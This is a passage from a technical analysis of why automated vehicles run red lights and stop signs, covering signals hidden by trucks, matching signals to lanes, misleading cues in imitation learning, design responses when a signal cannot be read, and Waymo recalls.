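FDOT's *Red-Light Running and Limited Visibility Due to LTV's* (2005), the Florida transport department's summary of the project, attributes the violations to the blocked view and concludes that people drove no differently behind large vehicles. The distances between vehicles complicate that explanation. Harb's calculations assume a driver's eye height of 1.14 metres, a bus 2.6 metres tall and a signal 6.4 metres high. At these heights, the signal comes into view when the driver's distance from it is 3.6 times the gap to the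 bus, so only drivers within about 20 metres of the bus should have seen it too late to stop comfortably. The average distance between the vehicles was 57 metres, measured centre to centre.

The distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 metres, so many drivers may have been much closer than the average. The thesis compares the groups' average distances, but it doesn't compare the distances of drivers who ran the light with those of drivers who stopped. Some drivers may have been able to see the signal but didn't look, perhaps because they were watching the bus.

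In a second experiment, Harb tested views blocked to the side. Drivers followed either a car or a larger vehicle, the size of a van or SUV, towards a junction without signals, where an oncoming car suddenly turned left and forced the vehicle in front to brake. Two of the 20 drivers following the car hit it, compared with eight of the 20 following the larger vehicle. (The thesis's significance test uses nine, but the difference is still significant with eight.) Drivers also followed the larger vehicle more closely, at an average of 23 metres instead of 35. A driver-assistance system that kept a fixed time gap would not follow larger vehicles more closely, but it would not leave extra room for the blocked view either.

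*The Influence of In-Vehicle Traffic Lights on Driving Characteristics* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes a newer Chinese experiment in which 50 people aged 20 to 40 drove in a simulator behind a truck that hid the signal. They followed the truck more closely when a display in the car showed the signal's colour and a countdown. This suggests that without the display, at least some drivers left extra distance because they could not see the light.

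Mohammed, Ghodrat Abadi and Hurwitz (2022), in *Red-light running violation during car following at high-speed signalized intersections*, used a simulator to study drivers who were closely followed by another vehicle. Because that vehicle was behind them, it did not block their view of the signal. The 53 participants ran the red light in 3.7 percent of 1,272 observations, or about 47 times. They did so more often when the vehicle behind was closer, but its type made no significant difference. In 59 percent of the violations, they entered the intersection between 1 and 1.5 seconds after the light turned red.

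The 3.7 percent is not a baseline for the Florida results because the speeds, timings and tasks were different. But the study suggests that a driver who sees a red light late may be less willing to brake hard when someone is close behind. An automated vehicle in that position also has to either run the light or risk a rear-end collision.

### Tests of automated systems

No published test appears to have measured how often an automated car runs a red light or stop sign that a truck has hidden. The closest studies cover partly hidden signals, hidden road users or simulated traffic.

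Fan and colleagues compared traffic-light detectors on difficult scenes. Models that used several video frames did much better than single-frame models when a signal was partly hidden or incomplete in the image. Their own network also gave steadier results when small or blurred signals appeared only intermittently. Using several frames should help when a passing vehicle briefly covers a light the car has already detected, but it does not help a car that has followed a truck all the way from the last junction, because no earlier frame shows the signal.

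In *Readiness Evaluation on Intersections for Automated Vehicle*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether an automated vehicle could detect the areas it must check before turning left at six real junctions with signals in Shanghai. It was more likely to fail when a vehicle ahead blocked the view, when there was more traffic, and when speeds were below 5 metres per second. Wider roads and larger turns were also associated with more failures. The results concern the vehicle's view of the space where other road users might be, not its ability to read signals.

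The *TruckV2X* dataset (2025) includes counts of the objects a truck hides from other vehicles and from roadside sensors within 120 metres. In one of its scenes, a truck blocks much of a car's view as the car enters a T-junction. *DRIFT* (2026), which estimates driving risk, takes its test scenes from moments when a heavy vehicle is within a set zone in front of the car. Researchers could use the same method to find recordings in which a truck hid a signal, if they also knew where the signals were.

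*An improved car-following model considering visual occlusion in heterogeneous traffic* (2025) simulates traffic at junctions with signals. When large vehicles made up more than 15 percent of traffic, the flow became much less stable. With a model that accounts for blocked views, the share of vehicles caught in the dilemma zone at a yellow light fell from 14.92 to 2.21 percent. These results depend on how the simulation represents drivers, so they indicate how much blocked views could matter but don't measure how often real cars fail.

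Official tests can also leave out trucks that block the view. *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范*, a draft standard from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局) for testing automated cars on closed tracks, places no truck in front of the car in either its basic traffic-light test or its stop-sign test. In the traffic-light test, the road has a limit of 40 km/h, and the light turns yellow when the car is 40 to 60 metres from the line. At that speed a car needs only about 26 metres to stop. It must stop within 2 metres of the line without crossing it, and start again within 3 seconds of the green. The stop-sign test has a similar rule for where the car must stop.

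The same draft does test another kind of blocked view. The car follows a vehicle that changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle, which the car must not hit. This would become a test of a hidden signal if a red light replaced the stationary vehicle and a tall truck that drives on through the junction replaced the vehicle in front.

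## Working out which signal applies and who goes first

A car can still run a red light when nothing blocks its view and it reads every colour correctly. Several signals are visible at once at a wide junction, and the software must work out which one applies to the car's movement, a task called signal-to-lane assignment. At a stop sign, it must work out who else has to stop.

### The right colour from the wrong signal

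Suppose a main road has a left-turn lane with its own arrow and a through lane with an ordinary signal. A side road meets it at an angle, so drivers on the main road can also see the signal that faces the side road. The signals go through three stages.

| Stage | Left arrow | Through signal | Side-road signal | Mistake that sends a car through a red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Green | Red | A car turning left follows the through signal |
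| 2 | Green | Red | Red | A car going straight follows the left arrow |
| 3 | Red | Red | Green | Either car follows the side-road signal |

In stage 1, the left-turning car would drive across oncoming traffic that probably has a green light too. A sharper camera would not prevent this. If the arrow and the through signal hang 3.6 metres apart, a camera with a focal length of 1,372 pixels shows them 82 pixels apart from 60 metres away. The software can easily read both at that separation, but it still has to determine which one applies to the car.

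The same mistake can make a car stop and then set off against a red light. If a left-turning car arrives in stage 3, its arrow and the through signal are both red, so it stops. When stage 1 begins, the through signal turns green, and a car following that signal by mistake drives off while its own arrow is still red. This could explain the cases in NHTSA's investigation in which FSD stopped and then entered the junction, but so could other faults.

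*One Perception, All Maneuvers* measures how often software misjudges which movements traffic signals allow. Given one image from a front camera, the software must decide whether the car may go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. The most important result is the false-go rate, the share of forbidden movements that the software marks as allowed.

| Method | Correct decisions | False-go rate | Allowed movements marked "stop" |
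|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own network | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Three general image-and-language models, fine-tuned | 90.3–91.3% | 26.1–28.1% | 2.7–4.5% |
| Matching the arrows on signals to movements | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Two systems that predict lane-to-signal links | 85.3–86.8% | 52.3–57.2% | 1.0–1.4% |

A method can make 87 percent of decisions correctly and still allow half of the forbidden movements, because most movements in the test are permitted. The published rates imply that only about 24 percent were forbidden, so software that always output "go" would be right 76 percent of the time. The figures come from single images without a map, and they don't measure how often a car would run red lights.

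When the annotators could not reliably tell which signal governed a movement, they recorded that no signal did, and the benchmark counts that as "go". A network trained on these labels may therefore learn to go when it is unclear which signal applies.

### Assignment with a stored link

A car with a prior map looks up which signals govern its lane or route. Possatti and colleagues chose those signals by hand for the Brazilian system. They also grouped signals that control the same movement and stand within 20 metres of one another, so the car could use one if it could not read another.

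A map's stored link between a signal and a lane can be wrong from the start. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (Monninger, Weber and Staab, 2023) reports 20 wrong labels among 279 pairs of signals and lanes in a published map of 12 junctions in Palo Alto, California. In one case, the map linked a left-turn signal to the oncoming lanes. A car relying on the map would have turned left on red. Two signals stood at nearly the same spot when seen from above, and the person labelling the map had apparently picked the wrong one.

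Monninger and colleagues found these errors by comparing the map with recorded traffic. Human drivers work out which signal applies to them whenever they cross a junction, so their movements show which one they are obeying. The method starts by assuming that every signal governs every lane on the approach. It drops the link between a signal and a lane only if significantly more than 5 percent of the vehicles crossing from that lane do so while the signal is red, at a strict significance level of 0.001. If the recordings contain 20 crossings from a lane, at least six must have happened on red before the method drops the link.

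This caution suits the task, because a missing link can make a car ignore its own red light, while a false link makes it obey a signal that doesn't apply to it. The method kept 98.3 percent of the real links, and 78.3 percent of the links it kept were real. For the 271 pairs it could classify, that works out to losing about three of 180 real links and keeping about 49 of 91 false ones. An alternative that scored patterns of braking, waiting and accelerating lost about one in five real links.

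A false link can still leave a car stuck. If the map also tied the through lane in the earlier example to the side-road signal, a car that waited for both signals would never leave, because they are never green together. The method also cannot separate two signals that always showed the same colour in the recordings, even if they differ at other times of day. Monninger and colleagues do not consider it ready for use in cars. It looks more useful for checking maps that people have drawn, which is how it caught the left-turn error.

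### Assignment without a map

A car without stored links between signals and lanes has to infer them from the scene. The simplest clue is position, since a signal often hangs over the lane it governs. But software that picks the signal nearest the centre of the image can choose the wrong one on a gentle bend. If the next lane's signal is 3.6 metres to the right of the car's own and both are 60 metres ahead, the car only has to point 1.7 degrees to the right of its own signal for the other to be nearer the centre.

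Arrows are a better clue where they exist. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the Karlsruhe group, used the arrows painted on the road, which are larger and easier to see than those on the signals. The software finds the painted arrows, decides which belong to the car's own lane, and matches those to the arrows on the signals. It matches a right arrow on the road to a right arrow on a signal or, if there is none, to a plain circle.

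On held-out images from the German dataset, the software correctly classified whether an arrow was relevant 96 percent of the time. On the team's own test drives in Karlsruhe, it still detected the painted arrows but was much worse at identifying which ones were relevant, and the team concluded that it needed retraining on data from their car. The software classified arrows by their type, size and position in the image, and a different camera changes the size and position.

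Painted arrows also disappear from view near the stop line or under other vehicles, so the software stores the relevant ones it detected earlier. A car that has followed a truck closely since the last junction may not have detected any. The truck could then hide both the signal and the arrows that help show which signal applies.

Researchers are also training networks to work out the whole layout of a junction. The standard public test for this is OpenLane-V2, which has two sets of 1,000 scenes each, according to *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026). The software must use images from cameras around the car to find the centreline of each lane and the "traffic elements", which include signals, signs and road markings. It must then predict which lanes lead into which others and which elements govern each lane.

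Scores have risen steadily but remain low. On the first set of scenes, a 2023 system called TopoNet scores 39.8 out of 100 overall and 23.9 for linking lanes to traffic elements. The best results in *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (2026), by Kim, Lee and colleagues, come from their own system, TopoReach, which scores 50.9 and 36.9. The linking score covers signs and markings as well as signals, and a link counts as missed if the software failed to find the lane or the element, so 36.9 does not mean that a car would pick the right signal 37 percent of the time. The overall score takes the square root of the link scores before averaging, which turns 36.9 percent into 60.7 and makes this part of the task look closer to solved than it is.

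Kim and colleagues also found that the test requires less understanding of junctions than it appears to. OpenLane-V2 includes a line for every path through a junction, so connected lanes always touch. A simple rule that joins lanes whose ends are within 3 metres of each other achieved 92.8 to 96.5 percent of the best possible score on these connections, about the same as the trained networks. When Kim and colleagues removed the lines inside junctions, leaving a typical gap of about 20 metres between connected lanes, the rule's result fell below half a percent.

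Knowing where each lane leads also helps match signals to lanes. TopoReach groups the lanes that enter a junction from the same side and uses the turns each lane allows to correct its links between lanes and signals. Without this step, a network can link a signal to only one of two neighbouring lanes when it governs both. The correction raised the lane-to-element score from 33.1 to 37.3 on the revised test.

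Even a system with a perfect score would not always identify the signal the car must obey, because the labels link each signal to a lane and not to a movement, such as a left turn. Nearly half of the lanes entering junctions in the first set allow more than one turn. In a lane shared by through and left-turning traffic, two correctly linked signals could show different colours, and the car would have to use its planned route to choose between them.

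### Who else has to stop

A stop sign doesn't always show whether cross traffic must also stop, which affects how far the car needs to see. A car starting from a standstill has to travel about 15 metres to clear a two-lane road, which takes 3.9 seconds when accelerating at 2 m/s². A vehicle on the cross road at 45 mph covers 78 metres in that time. If that vehicle doesn't have to stop, the car needs a clear view of about that length in both directions. At an all-way stop, cross traffic is already braking, so a much shorter view is enough.

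Suppose a parked truck limits the view to 40 metres and the software mistakes the junction for an all-way stop. A vehicle just out of sight when the automated car pulls out would arrive 2 seconds later. By then the car would have moved about 4 metres, and its front would be in the crossing road.

If the camera cannot read the ALL WAY plaque, the backs of the stop signs on the other roads can show that cross traffic must stop too. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that discards every sign facing away from the car as irrelevant, which is reasonable for speed limits but not for stop signs. Not seeing an octagon is only weak evidence that cross traffic has priority, because a truck or a tree may be hiding the sign.

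The behaviour of other vehicles is another clue. A driver on the cross road who stops with nobody in the way probably has a stop sign, while several who pass at full speed probably do not. A vehicle that merely slows down may be about to turn. *DriveFoundry* (2026), which trains driving models partly on questions about road scenes, includes an example of this kind. In the answers, *DriveFoundry* warns that a flashing indicator may have been left on by mistake, and that other cross traffic may still be coming after a vehicle on the cross street disappears from view.

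If the evidence is unclear, the safer assumption is that cross traffic will not stop, since being wrong then costs only a longer wait.

Besides recording who has priority, a map can help with hidden vehicles. In *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023), Damerow, Puphal and colleagues start with OpenStreetMap, a free public map that includes the outlines of buildings, and add lanes and priority rules. As the car approaches a junction, the software calculates which parts of the other roads the buildings hide. It places an imaginary car on every hidden stretch of a lane with priority over the car's own, at the point nearest the junction, and assumes that this imaginary car is approaching at a constant speed. It then compares the driver's speed with safer alternatives and warns the driver if the approach is too fast. Once the whole junction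 is in view, the software removes the imaginary cars and the real car can speed up again.

The method needs no radio link or equipment at the junction, and Damerow and colleagues report that it behaved much like a careful human driver at real junctions. It covers only buildings. Maps don't list parked trucks, so the software would have to measure them with the car's sensors. The assumed sensor range of 50 metres is also short for fast roads, since a vehicle at 45 mph covers it in 2.5 seconds.

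### Misleading cues in imitation learning

The methods described so far treat assignment as a separate step. Many newer systems instead use a single network that turns camera images directly into a planned path and is trained to imitate recorded human driving. Tesla's 2024 release notes for FSD version 12 described switching to such a network for city streets. The recordings aren't labeled with the reason the human stopped or set off, so the network learns to rely on whatever in the images best predicts the action.

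In the textbook example, retold in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. The brake warning lamp is lit whenever the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake in response to the lamp instead of in response to the hazard. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that more information can make a network drive worse for this reason.

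*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two other versions. A network given its own speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one given its recent history may learn to repeat its last action. Both habits predict human driving well because drivers nearly always keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier. They fail when the action should change, such as when a light turns red. In an experiment in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), a network that had learned to repeat its last action ignored a red light and drove through it.

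A neighbouring car could mislead a network in the same way. In most recordings of cars waiting at a light, the car in the next lane sets off at about the same time as the recording car, because both have the same signal. A network that started whenever its neighbour did would match the human driver almost every time, but it would wrongly start when a neighbour in a turn lane got a green arrow.

Some training data could strengthen this association. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that the makers of nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, inferred the colour of traffic lights from the movement of vehicles. They labelled a light green if vehicles were moving along the path it controls and red if the vehicles waiting for it were stopped or slowing. In data like these, the colour of the light matches other vehicles' movement partly because it was inferred from that movement.

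This could explain why some cars stop at a red light and then drive through it, but no published evidence shows that it happened in any of the FSD cases. It is also hard to tell apart from following the wrong signal, because when the next lane gets a green arrow, the car in that lane starts moving within a second or two.

Experiments on the software could separate the two. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) measures how much a plan depends on an object by removing that object from the software's input and having the software plan again. The paper explains that watching the system drive is not enough, because if a false cue accompanies the true one in all the training data, a system that relies on the false cue looks the same as one that relies on the true cue. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, built a driving model that takes a list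 of objects instead of images, so that they could easily add, move or remove one and see how the plan changed. To test the restarts, researchers could keep the light red and remove the neighbour, and if the car then stayed put, the neighbour was the cue.

Designers can also train the network in ways meant to give the signal more influence on the planned path. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) trained a network to report the state of the light and the stop line as well as plan a path. It also gave extra weight to the rare moments when drivers brake or set off. On recorded real driving, the share of red lights at which the planned path overshot the line fell only from 7.3 to 6.8 percent, and false stops at green lights increased. In a simulator, *DriveZero* (2026) cut violations from 3.88 to 2.03 percent by adding a training objective for red lights.

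### Learning from a driver who sees too much

Training in a simulator can introduce another misleading cue. To produce training data cheaply, researchers often have a rule-based program drive a simulated car, then train a network to imitate it. The program has the exact position and speed of everything in the simulated world, but the network receives only the car's sensor data. If the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, nothing in the network's images explains the braking. The network will then either learn nothing from the example or associate braking with something irrelevant in the images.

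Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested the effect of giving the teacher less information. They changed an existing teacher so that it ignored vehicles and pedestrians outside the student's view and reacted only to traffic lights within the camera's field of view. They also made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across them, because a student cannot measure those vehicles' speed exactly.

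They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each teacher. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for crashes and violations. On Longest6 v2, which has routes of about 2 kilometres, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two teachers drove about equally well, so the gain came from examples the student could follow.

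The students also steered towards the next point on the navigation route even when that meant cutting a turn, a problem that *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) had described. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network used these points and gave it three at a time instead of one, which raised the scores further, to 42.1 and 89.3. The final version, which used more data, a larger network, and radar in addition to cameras and lidar, reached 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive.

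The student still did worse than its teacher, finishing 87 percent of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation or crash, compared with the teacher's 97 percent. In a simulated town missing from its training data, it scored only 4.0 on a version of the driving score adjusted for long routes, compared with 14.7 when the training data included that town. Nguyen and colleagues changed several parts of the teacher's behaviour together, so the results do not show how much the rule about traffic lights contributed. As they describe it, that rule checks only whether a light is within the camera's field of view, so the teacher could still brake for a red light hidden behind a truck.

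Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would help with recordings of human drivers. People see roughly what the car's cameras see, but they may also remember that there is a signal beyond the truck and slow down before it comes into view. A network trained on that recording would then be learning from images that don't show why the driver slowed down.

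## What to do when the signal cannot be read

A driver who remembers that there is a signal beyond a truck can slow down before seeing it. Software can do the same, but only if its designers have decided what the car should do when a signal is expected but cannot be read. They have seven main options, most of which require the signal to be on the car's map, because otherwise the software has no basis for caution.

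| Response | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a longer gap behind a tall vehicle | The vehicle's height, and early notice of the signal from a map | A second or two, and other drivers may cut in |
| Change lane | A free lane that leads the same way | The risks of changing lanes close to a junction |
| Remember the last reading | A clear view a moment earlier | The light may have changed since |
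| Slow down so that a stop stays possible | The distance to the stop line, usually from a map | Delay, and surprise for the drivers behind |
| Treat the unseen signal as red | A map entry for the signal | Needless stops |
| Edge forward for a view | Room to move without blocking anyone | The front of the car may enter the crossing road |
| Ask a remote operator | A radio link and a free member of staff | Seconds or minutes at a standstill |

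### Getting a better view

A car can open a longer gap with little delay if it starts early. In the earlier example at 45 mph, with an overhead signal 25 metres past the stop line, the car needs a gap of 67 metres behind a tractor-trailer, but a 2-second gap is only 40 metres. Dropping back the other 27 metres makes the car arrive just 1.3 seconds later. If it drops back gently, driving 2 metres per second slower than the truck, this takes 13.5 seconds and 244 metres of road. The car therefore has to start about 350 metres from the signal, much further away than most cameras could read the lamp even on an empty road. Without a map that shows the signal that far ahead, the car would have to keep the longer gap behind every tall vehicle on any road that might have signals.

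In heavy traffic, other drivers will move into the space behind the truck. The camera can still see the signal over an ordinary car, but the automated car has to fall back again to keep a safe distance. A delivery van that moves in may block the view as the truck did.

The car can change lanes so that the truck no longer blocks its view. This takes about 5 seconds, or 100 metres at 45 mph, and the new lane has to lead where the car is going. Lanes often become turn-only near a junction, so a late change could give the car a clear view of a signal that doesn't apply to its route. Complaints about FSD already include cars that went straight on from turn-only lanes.

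### Remembering the last reading

If a truck cuts in after the camera has read the signal, the software can keep using that reading for a while, but how long it should do so depends on the colour. Suppose a signal stays green for 40 seconds and the camera last read it at a random moment in the green. The chance that it has stayed green since then falls by 2.5 percentage points every second, to 90 percent after 4 seconds. A yellow reading is more useful, because the light will be red within a few seconds. A red reading can also go out of date, but acting on it only makes the car wait. Software should therefore discard a green reading quickly and keep a red one until the camera reads something else.

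In the Toronto system, Wu and colleagues keep a signal's position after the camera loses it, because signals don't move, but discard its state after 15 frames, whatever the colour. To test this, they needed to know the colour of lights that the camera could not see. Public datasets do not record this, so they used their own signals and worked out the hidden colours from the sequence they had programmed.

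In one of the team's test sequences, a pedestrian blocked the view of the light, and the tracking software coped where the detector alone did not. The team's overall accuracy of 96.0 percent also covers flashing lights and ordinary misreadings, so it doesn't measure how well the memory works by itself. A pedestrian also blocks the view for much less time than a 20-metre truck.

A fixed stop sign's message does not change, so the software can remember the sign until the car reaches it. Carmakers appear to do this already. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested attacks on the sign recognition in commercially sold cars. Some attacks from earlier research worked every time against a particular function of one system, but they were much less successful overall. A likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember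 a detected sign until the car has passed its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to keep the camera from detecting it during the whole approach, while a fake sign may only need to be detected once.

Software that stores each detection needs only one good view of a stop sign, even if a truck hides the sign for the rest of the approach. The drawback is that it also stores false detections. Suppose the camera has a 1-in-1,000 chance in each frame of mistaking another object for a stop sign, and the object is in view for 100 frames. If the errors are independent and a single detection is enough to make the vehicle stop, the chance of a false stop is 9.5 percent. Requiring two detections in a row cuts it to about 0.01 percent. This would not help with a picture of a stop sign on the back of a van, because the camera could mistake it for a real sign in frame after frame.

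The software can also discard a remembered sign too soon. If the car's estimated position is a few metres too far forward, the software may register the sign as passed and discard it just before the car reaches the stop line. The folding stop sign on a school bus needs a separate rule, because the driver folds it away and the bus then leaves.

### Waymo's recall over junctions directed by police

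A police officer's hand signals override the traffic lights, and no map can record them in advance. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because a car that had stopped for an officer might not stay stopped. NHTSA's notice covers 4,488 vehicles that have Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation system and software older than an update of 17 September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026).

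Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the same number and says it is apparently the whole fleet. Some press reports give a lower count of 3,871, including one cited by The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. But eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* gives that figure for a recall of fifth-generation cars alone.

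The recall followed a collision. The taxi had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. This is the clearest case in the public record where a blocked view contributed to an automated car's failure to stay stopped, although the car lost sight of a person, not a signal.

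None of these accounts explains what the software did while the officer was out of sight. It may have waited only while it detected the officer, then gone back to obeying the traffic light, which could well have been green. A safer rule is that an order to stop holds until the officer waves the car on. This rule needs an exception for officers who leave when the traffic clears, because a car still waiting for a wave would block the lane. Hogan also notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the person waving a car through a red light might not be a police officer.

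### Slowing down and assuming red

The car has to slow down while the truck drives on, until the gap is at least 3 seconds. Slowing along with the truck at a 2-second gap does not help, because the distance between them shrinks as they slow, and in the example above the signal does not appear early enough for a normal stop at any speed.

The simplest approach when a truck hides the signal is to assume the light is red and brake for the stop line as usual. At 45 mph, the car starts braking 67 metres from the line. As the truck pulls away, the signal comes into view after about 1.5 seconds, when the car has slowed to 35 mph. If the light is red, the car is already braking at the right rate and stops at the line. If it is green, the software takes another half-second to release the brakes, and the car then accelerates back to 45 mph at 2 m/s², losing about 0.7 seconds in all.

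That is a small drawback, but the car has to know where the stop line is while the truck still hides it. A prior map can supply the position. If the car has only a navigation map that marks the junction, it could still slow down, but it might aim for the wrong point and stop several metres early.

The delay is longer if the signal never comes into view. Stopping fully and returning to 45 mph loses 8.4 seconds, plus any time spent waiting. Once the truck has gone, a car at the line should normally have a clear view. If it still detects no signal, the signal may be dark, the map may be out of date or the camera may be faulty. A car that waited for a green could then wait indefinitely. At a busy junction, about one vehicle leaves each lane every 2 seconds, so a car that sits through a 40-second green can hold up about 20 others.

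Early, gentle braking also gives the driver behind a better chance of stopping in time. Suppose that driver is 20 metres behind the automated car and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes to a stop at 3 m/s², the driver has to brake at about 3.5 m/s². If the car carries on until it is 40 metres from the line and only then detects a red light, it has to brake at 6.7 m/s², and the driver behind would need 10 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

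Needless braking will still cause some crashes, because some drivers are not paying attention. The driver behind may also have no reason to expect the braking, since that driver is further from the truck and may already see a green light over its roof.

A Level 2 car could use the same map entry to warn its driver that there is a signal behind the truck. The driver can't see the signal either, but would have more time to brake and would know why the car was slowing.

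### What the truck ahead reveals

The truck driver can probably see the signal, so what the truck does is evidence of its colour. Suppose the light is green 45 percent of the time. Suppose also that trucks drive on in 98 percent of cases when it is green, and in 5 percent when it is yellow or red. These numbers are illustrative. If the truck drives on, the chance that the light was green is

0.45 × 0.98 / (0.45 × 0.98 + 0.55 × 0.05) = 0.94

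The truck's behaviour raises the estimated chance of green from 45 to 94 percent, but a car that followed every truck through on this evidence would enter on yellow or red about once in 17 times. Slowing down until the signal appears delays the car by less than a second in the example above. The odds of green are 16 to 1, so driving on makes sense only if entering on yellow or red is less than 16 times as bad as slowing down needlessly. It is far worse than that, because entering on red can kill someone.

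Observing more trucks would not fix this. The risk would fall to 1 in 10,000 only if truck drivers drove on in about 0.008 percent of the cases in which the light was not green. Seeing a car in the next lane also drive on helps less than it seems to, because both drivers see the same late yellow and may both decide to get through before it turns red. If their decisions were independent, the second vehicle would raise the chance of green to 99.7 percent.

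The evidence is also out of date by the time the car reaches the junction. In the earlier example, the truck's front reaches the line 3 seconds before the car. With a 40-second green, there is about a 7 percent chance that the yellow begins in the 3 seconds when the truck can still get through but the car can't. This second risk would remain even if the truck driver definitely had a green light when choosing to drive on. Together, the two risks come to roughly 13 percent.

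The behavior of other vehicles is much more useful for inferring a red light than a green one. If the truck ahead stops, the chance that the light is green falls to under 2 percent, though the car has to stop behind it anyway. A steady stream of traffic crossing from the side road is better evidence, because it suggests the car has a red light even when the truck has driven through. Oncoming traffic is a weaker guide, because at many junctions one direction gets its green earlier or keeps it longer. A cautious system could use traffic to infer that an unseen light is red, but never to infer that it is green.

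Published methods for inferring signals from traffic mostly serve other purposes. The makers of the nuPlan recordings used vehicles' movements to label the colour of lights after the drive. Those labels can draw on what the vehicles did next, which a car on the road doesn't yet know. A Google patent from 2014, *Inferring State of Traffic Signal and Other Aspects of a Vehicle's Environment Based on Surrogate Data*, covers a car that makes and acts on such inferences while driving, but a patent doesn't have to include evidence of how often the method is right. Damerow and colleagues cite related work that uses the behaviour of other cars to infer whether a pedestrian may be in a place the sensors cannot see.

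### Edging forward and planning for hidden vehicles

Even when the car has identified a stop sign, it may be unable to see the cross traffic. It can stop at the line, then edge forward until its camera can see past the obstruction. At 1 metre per second, it can stop again within 0.7 metres. But a camera behind the windscreen is about 2 metres back from the front bumper, so the front of the car may enter the crossing road before the camera can see along it. Cameras or radar near the front corners would reduce this problem.

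Edging forward for a better view is less useful at a traffic light, because the car is not allowed to cross the stop line on red. It helps only if the car has stopped short of the line, and even then an overhead signal may end up above the camera's field of view as the car gets closer.

Software can choose a safe speed before reaching the junction by planning for vehicles it has not detected. Damerow and colleagues do this by placing imaginary cars in hidden lanes. Software can apply the same idea to traffic lights by assuming that a hidden signal is red.

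The method's results depend on what the map contains. OpenStreetMap usually lacks the exact position of each lane, so the team assumes a standard lane width, which in Germany may be wrong by up to 25 centimetres. They also simplify each building to an outline with no inward corners and ignore balconies. Filling in the corner of an L-shaped building overestimates the hidden area, so the car may slow down more than necessary. Ignoring a balcony underestimates the hidden area, so the car may not slow down enough.

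Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019) measured the benefit of a similar approach in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*. Their software uses the known road layout to estimate the risk from vehicles that may be in hidden areas. In tests on junction layouts from real maps, with up to five other vehicles, it had 4.8 times fewer collisions than a baseline method and gave a more comfortable ride. Most real junctions are busier than that, and the size of the benefit depends on how unsafe the baseline was.

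If the planner assumes the worst case everywhere, the car may never move. In the earlier example, where a parked truck limits the view to 40 metres, a hidden vehicle at 45 mph could always arrive before the car had cleared the road, so the car would wait until the truck left. If the planner assumed 20 mph instead, the car would have 4.5 seconds, just over the 3.9 it needs, but that assumption is dangerous on a 45 mph road. The car can solve this problem by edging forward, which improves its view and lets an approaching driver see it and slow down.

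### Remote operators and the San Francisco power cut

A remote worker can help a driverless car that has stopped and still cannot read the signal. Remote help is too slow for a moving car, which covers 100 metres in 5 seconds at 45 mph. The worker sees only what the car's cameras send, so a truck that blocks the cameras also blocks the worker's view. A person may be better at understanding an unusual scene but can still make mistakes. In January 2024, a remote worker sent a Waymo taxi through a red light.

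On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that hit about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service. According to eWeek, the taxis stopped because they could not drive without working signals.

Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as an all-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that this was right. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

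Asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution, because a camera can record a working LED signal as dark. A car that then treated the junction as an all-way stop could drive through a red light after waiting its turn. A dark signal is also hard to see at night, so a car without a map might not know that the junction had one.

The precaution failed because every car needed help for the same reason at the same time. Ten remote workers who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute, which may be plenty on an ordinary day. If 60 requests arrive every minute, 400 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to send one will wait 20 minutes for an answer.

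Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help, because a lamp that looks dark is much more likely to be off if the whole district has lost power. If a single signal failed without a wider power cut, the car still could not reliably tell whether the lamp was off.

Making a car less hesitant may also have risks, and an earlier Waymo recall is a possible example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to the report, Waymo designed the software with features to avoid holding up priority vehicles. One of these features may have made the taxis set off too soon.

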